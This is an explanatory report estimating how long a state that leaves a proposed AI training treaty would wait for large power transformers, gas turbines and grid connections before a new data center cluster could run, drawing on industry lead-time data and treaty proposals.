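# Transformer, turbine and grid-connection waits in a fast AI data center buildup after leaving a treaty

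## Leaving an AI treaty, and what a new cluster needs before it can run

An AI training cluster is a large set of specialised chips that work together on one model. The biggest clusters use as much electricity as a city. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, will need roughly as much as the population of Seattle uses, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Researchers have proposed treaties that would limit how much computing power states may put into training AI, and most of these proposals give states some way to leave. A state that leaves with the chips already in hand still needs a building, transformers and a supply of electricity before it can train anything. In the United States and Europe, arranging the power alone can take from two to seven years. Some people, usually citing China, expect a government that can give orders to its grid companies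 and factories to avoid most of that wait.

No treaty that limits AI training is in force. The Council of Europe (2026) has a binding convention on AI, with 21 signatories as of June, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI, with a first meeting to be held by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). That month their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither step set a limit on training. A few days later the UN Secretary-General asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage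 AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

The proposals go much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. (An "H100-equivalent", a common unit of computing capacity, is the capacity of one H100.) Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a similar ceiling and asks when the signatories should raise it.

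Both texts let a state withdraw lawfully after a notice period during which it remains bound by the treaty. The period is four months in Finke's recommendation and twelve in the draft treaty. Finke argues that governments will hesitate to join, or will cheat, if they cannot leave when their view of the risks changes. Scher and colleagues also require the departing state to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment during the notice period, or make them permanently inoperable. A state that complied would have no large clusters left to power, so the scenario of a fast buildup after withdrawal assumes either a weaker treaty or a state that keeps its chips in violation of a strong one.

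### Why the months after withdrawal matter

Scher and colleagues use "breakout time" for the period between a group's first attempt at superintelligence and its success. A lower bar is more useful for judging a withdrawal, so here the term means the time from the start of a buildup, whether forbidden or newly permitted, to an AI capability that matters militarily or strategically. That time is spent getting chips, powering them, and doing the training and research. Under the draft treaty, the governing council could cap yearly chip production so that no state can build up a stockpile that would shorten its breakout time after leaving.

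A country that already has the chips still has to power them and train a model on them. Training is short compared with a wait of several years for power. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might use 40% of that. At this rate, 100,000 H100s would cross the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about seven hours. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took around 5 × 10^26 operations, which the same cluster would finish in about five months.

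How much a few months matter to the other parties depends on how quickly they can react. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading AI power and a follower six months behind, and calls the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance the "response window". In the model's main example, a follower that starts racing on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch the halted leader. If it starts a year into the pause, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The capability gap is the same each time, but the follower catches up faster because Gan assumes computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. To stay ahead, the leader must notice the advance and restart its own program before the follower catches up, so noticing after ten months would be soon enough if the follower started racing at the beginning of the pause, but too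 late if it started a year in.

These numbers come from a scenario, not from measurements, and rivals would not have to detect a withdrawal that a state formally announces. Still, the model helps show why electricity matters. Gan counts chips, data centers and electricity together as "compute", so every chip in the model can run. The follower gains nothing from chips it cannot yet run. If it had to wait six months for a transformer, that wait alone would be longer than the 5.7-month window two years into the pause, and the other parties could use the time to negotiate, impose sanctions or restart their own work.

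The remaining members might well know how many chips a departing state had. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that inspectors track chips through the supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centers. It is much harder to estimate how soon the state could run those chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how long a state would need to build an AI data center as an open research question.

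### From the power station to the chip

A power station's generator typically produces electricity at 10,000 to 30,000 volts. At that voltage, long-distance lines would lose much of the energy as heat. A generator step-up transformer beside the power station therefore raises the voltage, usually to several hundred thousand volts. A tenfold rise in voltage cuts the current needed to carry the same power to a tenth, and because the heat lost grows with the square of the current, the loss falls to a hundredth.

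A transmission line then carries the power to a substation, a fenced yard where lines meet and circuit breakers can cut off a faulty one. Another line, which the grid company may first have to build, runs from there to the data center's own substation, where one or more large power transformers bring the voltage back down to tens of thousands of volts. Manufacturers build these transformers to order, commonly with ratings of 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more.

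The power then passes through switchgear, cabinets of breakers and switches that divide the supply among the buildings and disconnect any faulty circuit. Small transformers beside the computer halls reduce the voltage to a few hundred volts, and cables carry the power to the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers. Power supplies in the rack convert alternating current to direct current, and a final set of converters next to the chip lowers the voltage to about one volt. Batteries and diesel generators provide backup if the main supply fails.

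A site needs every link in this chain, and an old building may not be adequate for the last one. According to Epoch AI, a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips uses over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data center, so it needs liquid cooling. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* reports that Meta demolished a data center that was still under construction because its design could not supply enough power per rack.

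A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, about what a thousand American homes draw, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Transformer makers rate their products in megavolt-amperes (MVA) instead. In an alternating-current system, the voltage and current can fall slightly out of step, and some of the current then flows back and forth without doing useful work. The transformer still has to carry that current, so MVA measures the whole flow, while MW measures only the useful part. At a typical ratio of 0.95 MW per MVA, a 100 MVA transformer delivers 95 MW.

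IT power is what the chips and servers draw, excluding cooling and electrical losses. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, based on Nvidia's data sheet for its DGX H100 server. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) lists that server at 10.2 kW for eight chips, which makes 127.5 MW for 100,000. Meta's cluster of 24,000 H100s had 30 MW of IT capacity, or 125 MW per 100,000 chips, according to *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives a lower estimate of about 10 MW for 10,000 chips, or 100 MW per 100,000.

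The grid has to supply more than the IT power. Epoch AI cites an average ratio of total power to IT power of 1.14 for specialised AI facilities in 2023. At that ratio, the 130 MW cluster needs about 148 MW at the site boundary, or 156 MVA of transformer capacity. Two 100 MVA transformers could carry that load, but an owner who wanted to keep running after one failed would buy three.

Newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater data center to hold about five million H100-equivalents and need 3.3 GW, or 66 MW per 100,000 H100-equivalents, including cooling. The power a country needs after leaving the treaty therefore depends a good deal on which chips it has kept.

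### Lead time and the critical path

The lead time of a piece of equipment is the time from order to delivery. Manufacturers and analysts usually publish it as a single number, but it consists of queue time, when the order waits for a factory slot, and making time, which covers design, building, testing and shipping.

Suppose a factory has 15 months of work ahead of a new order for a large transformer, and the transformer takes nine months to make. The lead time is 24 months. If the government tells the factory to fill this order first, the transformer arrives after about nine months, while another customer waits longer. Priority doesn't shorten the nine months of manufacturing. The buyer can shorten that only with a simpler or standard design, more shifts at the factory, or a transformer that somebody already has in a yard.

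The wait for a grid connection has the same two parts. A project first waits its turn with the grid operator's engineers, then waits while they study the connection and crews build it.

A shorter lead time may not get the cluster running any sooner. A project's finishing date depends on its longest chain of dependent tasks, which engineers call the critical path. Suppose that a state starts three tasks at once after leaving a treaty. Moving its chips out of storage takes three months, putting up a building takes 12, and arranging power takes 30. This last figure is the time to power, meaning the time from the decision to build until the site can draw the electricity its chips need. Once all three tasks are done, installation and testing take two more months, so the cluster runs after 32 months. The table shows what happens when the state speeds up parts of this work (all figures are invented,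 in months).

| Change | Chips | Building | Power | Cluster runs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 12 | 30 | 32 |
| Building in half the time | 3 | 6 | 30 | 32 |
| Power in 18 months | 3 | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| Power in 6 months | 3 | 12 | 6 | 14 |

Halving the construction time would not start the cluster any sooner, because the finished building would wait two years for power. Getting power faster helps until the wait falls to 12 months, the original construction time. Below that, construction sets the start date, so if the state cuts the wait for power to six months, the last six months of that reduction don't start the cluster any earlier.

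The longest task varies a lot between projects. According to Epoch AI's guide, the developer of the Abilene site planned to reach 1.2 GW two years after breaking ground, while xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 cluster in 122 days, after hearing that it would take two years.

### The argument in four premises

A state-directed economy, in the sense that matters here, is one whose government can order grid companies, manufacturers and large users to put a chosen project first. The case that such a state could move from withdrawal to a running cluster unusually fast rests on four premises:

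1. The state has generation to spare, where and when the cluster needs it.
2. It can get the equipment without joining the world queue.
3. It can connect a large site without years of waiting.
4. Power, and not chips or buildings, would otherwise set the date.

If all four hold, withdrawal yields a running cluster sooner than it would elsewhere.

The first premise requires spare power at the hour of highest demand and existing lines that can carry it to the site. A big grid doesn't guarantee either, but the size of China's grid makes the premise appealing there. Epoch AI calculates that 30 GW, the top of its range for all AI data centers in the United States by late 2027, equals about 5% of average American generation and 2.5% of Chinese. The second premise mainly concerns time in the queue, since the state's own factories also need time to make a transformer. The third covers both the wait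 for a study and the construction of any lines the study shows are needed.

A state could make up for a failure of the third premise by generating power on site, but it would then depend more on the second, because it would also need turbines or engines. Nothing makes up for a failure of the fourth, because if the chips or the building are ready last, satisfying the other three premises saves no time.

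An American company that faces a long wait for a grid connection may run its site on its own gas generators until the connection is ready, which the industry calls bridge power. To be faster than elsewhere, a state-directed economy has to power its site before that company does, which can be earlier than the date in the grid operator's queue.

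## Large power transformers

Large power transformers take longer to arrive than any other grid equipment a new cluster needs. American buyers waited about two and a half years for one in 2025, although a factory can probably make one in a year or less, and the rest of the wait is time in the queue. A government that could move an order to the front of the queue would therefore remove much of its wait, provided the factory could also get the steel, copper and parts.

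### How a transformer works, and why each one is different

A transformer has two sets of copper coils, called windings, around a shared steel core. Alternating current in one winding magnetises the core in one direction and then the other, 50 or 60 times a second, and the changing magnetism produces a voltage in the other winding. The voltages are in the same proportion as the numbers of turns:

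V₁ / V₂ = N₁ / N₂

A transformer that steps 345,000 volts down to 34,500 needs ten times as many turns in its high-voltage winding as in its low-voltage winding. The current rises tenfold, so the low-voltage winding needs much thicker copper.

The core is made of grain-oriented electrical steel, which mills roll and heat so that its crystals line up and it magnetises easily in one direction. Factories build the core from thin sheets because the changing magnetic field would drive wasteful currents through a solid block. The core and windings sit in a tank of oil, which insulates them and carries their heat to radiators. The conductors pass through the tank wall inside insulated sleeves called bushings, and a tap changer changes the number of winding turns in use to keep the output voltage steady.

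Two transformers of the same capacity can differ considerably. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014) describes two units rated at 300 MVA. One links 230,000-volt lines to 115,000-volt lines and weighs 170 tons. The other, a generator step-up transformer that raises 13,800 volts to 345,000, weighs 185 tons and is 13 feet longer. Designs also depend on how much the buyer will pay for better steel to reduce losses, and on what the railways and bridges along the delivery route can carry. Manufacturers build only about 1.3 units per design, so most orders begin with new engineering, and one utility's spare often won't fit another's substation.

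### From design to delivery

Utilities normally buy only from manufacturers whose factories they have inspected and approved. Approval can take several years, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, and comes before the lead time starts. The utility then sends its specifications to the approved firms and invites bids.

Once a firm has the order, its engineers settle the design, balancing the cost of copper and steel against electrical losses. Workers cut and stack the core sheets, wind paper-insulated copper conductor into coils, and fit the coils onto the core. Much of this is skilled manual work because a factory often makes only one or two transformers of each design, according to Doble Engineering's *Core-Form Transformer Manufacturing Process*.

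The core and windings then go into an oven to dry. Paper and pressboard insulation naturally holds 8–10% moisture by weight, according to the American manufacturer VTC, and that moisture weakens the insulation and makes it age faster. The engineering website Your Electrical Guide estimates that drying a 220,000-volt unit with hot air and a vacuum can take more than seven days. VTC uses hot vapor instead. The tank has to be ready before drying ends, or the insulation starts to absorb moisture again. Workers assemble the unit in a clean hall, since even a little dust can impair it, and fill the tank with oil. Engineers then test the voltage ratio, the power rating and the impedance, which is the unit's resistance to alternating current.

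Before a transformer is shipped, the crew drains the oil and removes the bushings and radiators. The rest can still weigh roughly 200 to 300 tons, while a normal railway load is about 100 tons. It travels on a special Schnabel railcar or on a road trailer that can occupy two lanes. North America had only about 30 Schnabel railcars in 2014. A road journey needs a permit from every state on the route, and officials may want to inspect the bridges first. At the substation, another crew reassembles the transformer, refills it with oil and tests it again.

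Drying takes about a week, but high-voltage bushings, which suppliers usually customise for each transformer, had lead times of up to five months in 2014. A manufacturer can order them while it builds the core and windings, so they need not add five months to the total. The Department of Energy estimated that manufacturing a large transformer took more than six months.

### Lead times since the pandemic

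Before the pandemic, large power transformers typically took 7 to 14 months from order to delivery, according to *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026), an analysis by the research firm PTR. The average US wait for transformers then rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (NIAC, 2024), a draft report by a council that advises the US government on infrastructure. The report gives a range of 80 to 210 weeks for large units.

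Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) reports that waits shortened slightly during 2025. In the second quarter, the average wait was 128 weeks for power transformers, ten fewer than in the previous quarter, and 143 weeks for generator step-up transformers, four fewer.

Several estimates published in 2026 are longer. Analysts at the consultancy PwC estimate waits of up to four years for high-capacity units, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints*. Fayyaz gives waits for large units of 48 to 60 months in Europe, up to 60 months in some North American cases, and about 12 months in the Asia-Pacific region.

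PwC's four years is a maximum and Wood Mackenzie's 128 weeks is an average, so the two figures don't show that the average wait doubled within a year. Wood Mackenzie also groups transformers by type, not voltage, so its average includes units that are smaller and easier to make than those at the top of PwC's range. In November 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) still gave the lead time as "more than two years", which fits an average near the 2025 level.

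Waits depend on region as much as on size. The Asia-Pacific wait is about a fifth of the European one, but a foreign buyer can't simply order from Asia and get the same delivery time because, according to Fayyaz, demand in China and India takes up much of the region's output.

Some sellers say they can deliver sooner. Patrick Tarver, a broker interviewed for POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, denies that there is a shortage and says he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the initial drawings. He thinks utilities wait so long because their approval rules limit them to a few familiar manufacturers. Tarver sells transformers, and POWER's reporter found his claim hard to check. His estimate also leaves out the part of the lead time before the drawings are approved. But if he is even partly right, a buyer willing to accept an unfamiliar factory could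 save many months without any government order.

### How much of the wait is queue time

Lead times from years when factories were less busy give a rough upper limit on how long a large transformer takes to build. In 2010, American factories delivered large transformers 5 to 12 months after the order, and foreign factories took 6 to 16 months, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Some of that time must have been spent waiting in a queue, so 12 months is probably enough to build most units.

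The upper end looks more realistic for the largest units. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Electric Grid Supply Chain Review* (2022) estimates that American factories used only about 40% of their capacity in 2019, so they can't have had much of a queue. But Fayyaz says a typical large unit took 12 to 14 months before the pandemic. Most units came from abroad, though, and the foreign factories may have been busier.

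The table subtracts a making time of 6 or 12 months from recent lead times (all figures in months).

| Lead time | Total | Queue if making takes 6 | Queue if making takes 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformer, US average, mid-2025 | 29.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Step-up transformer, US average, mid-2025 | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| High-capacity unit, worst case, 2026 | 48 | 42 | 36 |

On these estimates, queue time makes up 60–80% of the average wait for a power transformer and a larger share of the longest waits. The time it takes to build one may have grown since 2010, because the makers of bushings and tap changers now have queues too. A factory that moved one transformer to the front of its schedule could still have to wait for a bushing. To get the full benefit of priority, a government would also have to order the suppliers to give that transformer's parts priority.

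A buyer without government backing can also reduce its later wait by joining the queue early. ESS News reports that some American developers now pay a premium for production slots before choosing a site. Utilities also sign agreements of two to five years with one manufacturer, which can deliver repeat units faster because the design already exists. A state planning to leave a treaty could do either before announcing its withdrawal, so the wait would run during the notice period or earlier. Ordering early requires knowing the voltage and capacity well in advance, though a slot reservation can leave some of that open.

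### What limits output

US demand for step-up transformers rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, and demand for substation power transformers rose by 116%. *Mind the gap*, by Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske, attributes much of the rise in step-up demand to new solar and wind farms, each of which needs at least one step-up transformer. Utilities also needed transformers to replace old equipment and to connect data centers and factories. According to POWER, Wood Mackenzie estimated that power transformer supply would fall about 30% short of demand in 2025.

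Grain-oriented electrical steel is one of the inputs in shortest supply. The core of a 300 to 500 MVA transformer needs 85 to 110 tons of it, and few mills worldwide make the best grades. The United States had two producers in 2013 and now has one, Cleveland-Cliffs. The U.S. Department of Energy found in 2022 that domestic production couldn't meet demand at the quality and price of imports. Electric cars add to the strain on supply because their motors use a different electrical steel that the same mills can produce. The Korean steelmaker POSCO doubled its capacity for motor steel in 2017 and planned to make less transformer steel, which was less profitable.

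American transformer factories partly avoid the steel shortage by importing finished transformer cores. Imported steel carries a 50% tariff, but cores from Canada and Mexico are exempt if they meet the terms of the regional trade agreement. Manufacturers therefore import far more finished cores than steel, according to Wood Mackenzie.

Suitable copper wire is harder to find than copper itself. Large windings use bundles of separately insulated strands that swap positions along their length so that each carries an equal share of the current. Manufacturers told Wood Mackenzie that wire meeting the required specifications was in limited supply. They also reported a shortage of skilled workers. Factories can't quickly automate these workers' jobs because nearly every transformer is different.

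Testing can also delay production. Plants that make large transformers usually make smaller ones too, and test them all in the same space. The Department of Energy's 2022 review suggests that adding test space, which would be cheaper than building whole factories, could remove the manufacturing bottleneck.

Fayyaz reports that factories for large transformers run at about 70% of capacity on average worldwide, even though customers in the West wait for years. This also suggests that floor space is not the main problem. Either the factories lack parts, workers or free test bays, or European factories are fully booked while others elsewhere sit idle. The first explanation matters more for a government that needs transformers quickly, because ordering a factory to run at full capacity would achieve little if it had no bushings.

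Manufacturers have good reason to be cautious about expanding, because margins are low, plants are expensive, and demand rises and falls. Four new or expanded plants began making large transformers in the United States between 2010 and 2013. By 2019, American factories were using about 40% of their capacity, while imports supplied 82% of the units. Today's boom could also leave factories with unused capacity. Wood Mackenzie expects the American shortage of step-up transformers to shrink from over 700 units in 2025 to 140 in 2030, partly because federal support for renewable energy has fallen.

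Siemens Energy expects to start production at its first American factory for large transformers, in Charlotte, North Carolina, in early 2027. Hitachi Energy is spending $457 million on a plant in South Boston, Virginia, that should be the country's largest by 2028, as POWER reports. Both projects are part of a wave of investment that began in 2023, so a new plant seems to take two to four years from announcement to production. A state that began building a transformer factory on the day it left a treaty would get its first transformer later than if it had ordered one that day and waited the average time for an American buyer. Expanding an existing plant is probably quicker and certainly cheaper. Virginia Transformer is spending $40 million to raise output at its Georgia plant by 70%.

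### The Johns Hopkins forecast for 2030

*Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, Johns Hopkins University, 2026) estimates whether the United States will have enough transformers and related equipment through 2030. Manufacturers rarely publish their capacity, so Yao and Dvorkin instead examined whether manufacturers could get enough metal.

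Yao and Dvorkin first calculate how much equipment the country needs each year, for growth and to replace old units. They assume that the share of transformers that has failed by age t follows a standard reliability curve:

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/α)^β]

With their main values for transformers, α = 49.6 years and β = 4.6, the median unit lasts about 46 years. They then calculate how many tons of ten materials, such as copper, steel and nickel, each type of equipment contains per gigavolt-ampere (GVA, or 1,000 MVA) of capacity. They use international trade and production tables to estimate how much of each material will reach the manufacturers. Finally, the model allocates the materials so that no year's production uses more of any metal than is available.

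Electricity demand grows by 1.8% a year in the baseline scenario and by 2.8% in the high-growth scenario, where more of the planned data centers open. Yao and Dvorkin also tested changes to the high-growth scenario. In one, the supply of materials from countries outside the main American alliances and trade agreements falls by 70%, except from a few neutral states. In another, utilities use sensors to run existing transformers harder when conditions allow, which cuts the need for new ones by 10%.

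| Scenario | Transformer shortfall in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None |
| High growth | 107 GVA (14.5%) |
| High growth, shorter equipment lifetimes | 93 GVA (12.6%) |
| High growth, existing transformers run harder | 33 GVA (5.0%) |
| High growth, trade disruption | 185 GVA (25.0%) |

Shorter lifetimes reduce the gap because they move many replacements to the years before 2025. Even with high growth, the model shows no transformer shortage before 2030. But copper runs short from 2027 in every case, which affects other equipment before transformers.

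That timing partly reflects a rule in the model. When metal is short, the grid's transformers get it before solar and wind equipment, and data centers' own equipment comes last. The small transformers that serve data centers are a separate class, and in the baseline scenario they fall 49.5% short in 2027. They use about four times as much copper per unit of capacity as ordinary transformers. Tuddenham reports that Dvorkin expects transformers in practice to go first to the buyers who pay the most. A large data center company can usually outbid a small utility, so the forecast is a better guide to the national shortage than to the wait for one well-funded cluster.

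The model shows no shortage in 2025 or 2026, when buyers were actually waiting more than two years. Raw metal supply therefore can't explain the present queue, which must come from factors the model leaves out, such as factory capacity, specialised parts and labor. Yao and Dvorkin acknowledge that these limits could make real shortages worse than they estimate. But the model also leaves out price rises, stockpiles and substitution, any of which could make shortages milder.

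The result also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of how much of the electrical-machinery category consists of transformers and similar equipment. The trade tables don't list this equipment separately, so Yao and Dvorkin assign it 4.6% of the category. Using 4.15% or 4.99%, the lowest and highest values in the past decade's data, changes the high-growth shortfall for all equipment from 28.5% to 36.7% or 21.4%, respectively. The 14.5% figure for transformers is best read as a sign that metal could become a second bottleneck by 2030.

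### What a 1 GW site needs

At the ratios given earlier for power and cooling, a site that draws 1 GW could run about 675,000 H100s. With 0.95 MW of useful power per MVA, it needs 1,000 / 0.95 ≈ 1,050 MVA of transformer capacity at its grid connection. Four 300 MVA units provide 1,200 MVA. If one failed, the other three could supply only 855 MW, so a careful owner would buy a fifth.

American buyers bought about 750 large power transformers in 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, so an order of five would be less than 1% of a year's purchases. A government could move that order to the front of the queue without delaying other buyers much.

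Inside the site, the same power passes through small transformers beside the computer halls. If each is rated at 2.5 MVA, the site needs about 420 of them before any allowance for failures. Yao and Dvorkin assume 1.25 MVA of this transformer capacity per MW of load, which would raise the number to 500. If the electricity comes from a new power station, its generators also need step-up transformers. At the study's ratio of 1.1 MVA per MW, a 1 GW station needs 1,100 MVA, or another four 300 MVA units.

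The table below gives average US lead times from Wood Mackenzie. Its figures for small units are for three-phase pad-mounted transformers, which stand in metal cabinets on concrete bases.

| Equipment | Number for 1 GW | Early 2025 (weeks) | Mid-2025 (weeks) | Mid-2025 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-up transformers, 300 MVA | 4, if the power station is new | 148 | 143 | 33 |
| Power transformers, 300 MVA | 4 and a spare | 138 | 128 | 29.5 |
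| Small transformers, 2.5 MVA | about 420 | 30 | 46 | 11 |
| Switchgear | varies with the design | 47 | 44 | 10 |

An ordinary buyer who ordered everything on the same day would receive the small transformers and switchgear more than a year and a half before the large transformers. If a government used priority to get the large transformers in nine months, the small ones and the switchgear would arrive last, unless it had given them priority too. The wait for small transformers grew by 16 weeks in one quarter of 2025, and Wood Mackenzie expects their shortage to get worse as data centers and factories buy more of them.

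The site can start operating before all its equipment arrives. One 300 MVA transformer can supply 285 MW, enough for about 190,000 H100s, and needs only 120 of the small transformers downstream. For a state trying to build quickly, the delivery date of the first large transformer may therefore matter more than that of the fifth.

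## Heavy-duty gas turbines

A new cluster needs transformers wherever its electricity comes from, but it needs new turbines only if existing power stations can't supply it. A country with enough spare capacity at peak demand may need none, in which case the wait for turbines wouldn't delay its start. Builders in the United States often can't count on such a surplus, and many turn to natural gas. The largest gas turbines are hard to get, and in July 2026 the American manufacturer GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, as Martucci reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026).

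### How the machine works

A heavy-duty gas turbine weighs several hundred tons and burns gas to turn a shaft. At one end, a compressor squeezes air to about 20 times atmospheric pressure. Burners add gas and ignite it, heating the mixture to around 1,600 °C in the newest models. The hot gas then expands through several rows of blades and pushes them round. More than half of the power they produce goes to drive the compressor, and the rest turns a generator. The biggest models deliver over 400 MW. (Builders in a hurry also use smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells on site, which have their own supply chains.)

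On its own, a large gas turbine converts about 43% of the fuel's energy into electricity. Most of the remainder leaves in the exhaust, which is still hotter than 600 °C. A combined-cycle plant uses that exhaust to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine. If the steam side converts 36% of the leftover energy, the efficiency of the whole plant is:

0.43 + (1 − 0.43) × 0.36 ≈ 0.635

The plant therefore generates almost 50% more electricity from the same gas. A 400 MW gas turbine becomes part of a 590 MW plant, approximately, and two such plants could supply a 1 GW data center with some margin. The builder can run the gas turbines first and add the steam equipment later. Until then, the plant burns about 48% more gas per unit of electricity, which a government racing for an AI capability might well accept.

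### Why three companies dominate

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines. Their main advantage is long experience in keeping metal blades intact in gas hotter than the blades' melting point. A newcomer needs the alloys, the cooling designs and years of operating data. It also needs customers willing to buy an unproven model, but a power station's lenders want evidence that the model has already run for thousands of hours.

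Maintenance favors the established firms too. The hottest parts wear out after a few years, and owners commonly sign long service contracts with the original maker. Services made up $93 billion of GE Vernova's $197 billion backlog in the third quarter of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). Those figures cover the whole company, including its wind and grid businesses, but they suggest how much a maker can earn after the sale. A company with no turbines in operation can't use this income to subsidize its first sales.

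The long waits may be weakening this hold on the market. ServerNews also reports that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy by number of gas turbine orders in the United States. For a Chinese buildup, China's own turbine makers matter more than Doosan.

### Blades and vanes

The blades and vanes of the hot section, just behind the burners, are the hardest parts to make in quantity. The vanes are fixed and direct gas onto the blades, which spin with the shaft. Both are hollow nickel-alloy castings. Cooler air from the compressor flows through channels inside them and out through small holes, forming a thin protective layer over the surface. A ceramic coating keeps out more of the heat.

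To make a blade, a foundry shapes a ceramic core to match the cooling channels. Workers mold wax around the core, coat the wax with layers of ceramic to form a shell, and melt the wax out. They pour liquid alloy into the gap under vacuum and draw the mold slowly out of the furnace, so that the metal solidifies from one end to the other. The crystals grow along the blade's length, or a single crystal fills the whole part. This helps because hot metal under load tends to stretch and crack where crystals meet across the direction of the pull. Chemicals dissolve the core, and the foundry X-rays the part, drills the holes and sends the blade for coating. The foundry scraps the blade if the core has shifted slightly or a stray crystal has formed.

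Few foundries can do this for parts as large as those in a power turbine. The two best known, Howmet and Precision Castparts, also cast blades for jet engines, so turbine makers compete with the aviation industry for furnaces and skilled workers. The foundries must also supply replacement blades for every turbine already in service, which leaves less capacity for new ones. An assembly plant that added a second shift would soon run out of castings unless the foundries expanded too.

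### Why the makers expand cautiously

Turbine makers have had excess capacity before. In November 2017, Siemens estimated that the world would need about 110 large gas turbines a year, while manufacturers could build around 400. It announced about 6,900 job cuts, most in its power divisions. The next month General Electric, GE Vernova's former parent, announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business, and in 2018 it wrote off about $22 billion of that business's value. Suppliers that had invested for higher volumes also suffered.

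The companies now have plenty of cash. GE Vernova expects free cash flow of $16–17 billion in 2026 and has doubled its share buyback authorization to $20 billion (Phillips, *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*, 2026). Siemens Energy announced additional buybacks of up to €9 billion after a record financial year (Windkraft-Journal, *Alle Finanzziele erreicht*, 2026). Both could pay for more factory space if they expected the demand to last. A government could persuade them to expand by promising to buy the output, but new foundry capacity would still take years to build and qualify.

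Manufacturers are still expanding production. By October 2025 GE Vernova had added hundreds of manufacturing workers and machines, according to Utility Dive (2025). It plans to raise annual output from about 20 GW to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. In September 2026 its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said the company was speeding up its capacity additions by 50% in 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *GE Vernova (GEV) Has a $176 Billion Backlog* (2026). The 50% applies to the additions, so total output will rise by much less. Mitsubishi is also modernising its turbine production.

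### From reservation to running plant

A buyer usually starts with a slot reservation, a payment that holds a place in the maker's production schedule. The buyer may make this payment before it has a permit, a gas supply or a final site. If the project goes ahead, the two sides sign a firm order, which fixes the model, the price and the delivery date, and the buyer pays in installments as work proceeds. If the project does not go ahead, the buyer typically loses the reservation payment and the maker can sell the slot to someone else.

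A delivered turbine can't supply electricity until it has foundations, a gas pipeline, a generator, a step-up transformer and a connection to the load. A combined-cycle plant also needs a boiler, steam turbine and cooling system. Building a combined-cycle plant takes roughly two to three years, and building one with only gas turbines takes perhaps one to two. A well-organised owner can do much of this work before the turbine arrives, so only part of the construction time adds to the wait for delivery.

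GE Vernova reports firm orders and reservations as one total, which rose from 55 to 62 GW in the third quarter of 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). That October, Strazik expected the total to approach 70 GW by December, but the company reported 83 GW in its next results.

| End of | GE Vernova gas turbines under contract (GW) |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 55 |
| September 2025 | 62 |
| December 2025 | 83 |
| March 2026 | 100 |
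| June 2026 | 116 |
| December 2026, company forecast | at least 130 |

Of the 116 GW, 53 GW were firm orders. The other 63 GW were reservations, which project owners could still cancel, though headlines often include them in the backlog.

Siemens Energy booked 15 GW of turbine orders in its spring quarter, taking its backlog to 69 GW, and Mitsubishi had 35 GW of orders, according to Jaffe (2026), an energy writer for the training company EUCI. GE Vernova signed 20 GW in the spring quarter. These totals aren't strictly comparable, because GE Vernova's includes reservations and Mitsubishi's covers only large turbines. *Rekordquartal!: Gasturbinen-Boom bei Siemens Energy* (2026) reports that buyers across the industry ordered 38 GW in three months, 71% more than a year earlier, with Siemens Energy in the lead. Siemens Energy's 15 GW would put it first only if that count left out many of GE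 Vernova's reservations.

Demand has since cooled somewhat. Strazik told investors on October 28 that orders and reservations had slowed, as Martucci reported in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (2026). ServerNews reports that GE Vernova has signed 52 GW of new agreements since January. The amount under contract grew by 17 GW in the first quarter, so the company must have signed at least that much then. Subtracting this and the second quarter's 20 GW leaves at most 15 GW for the third.

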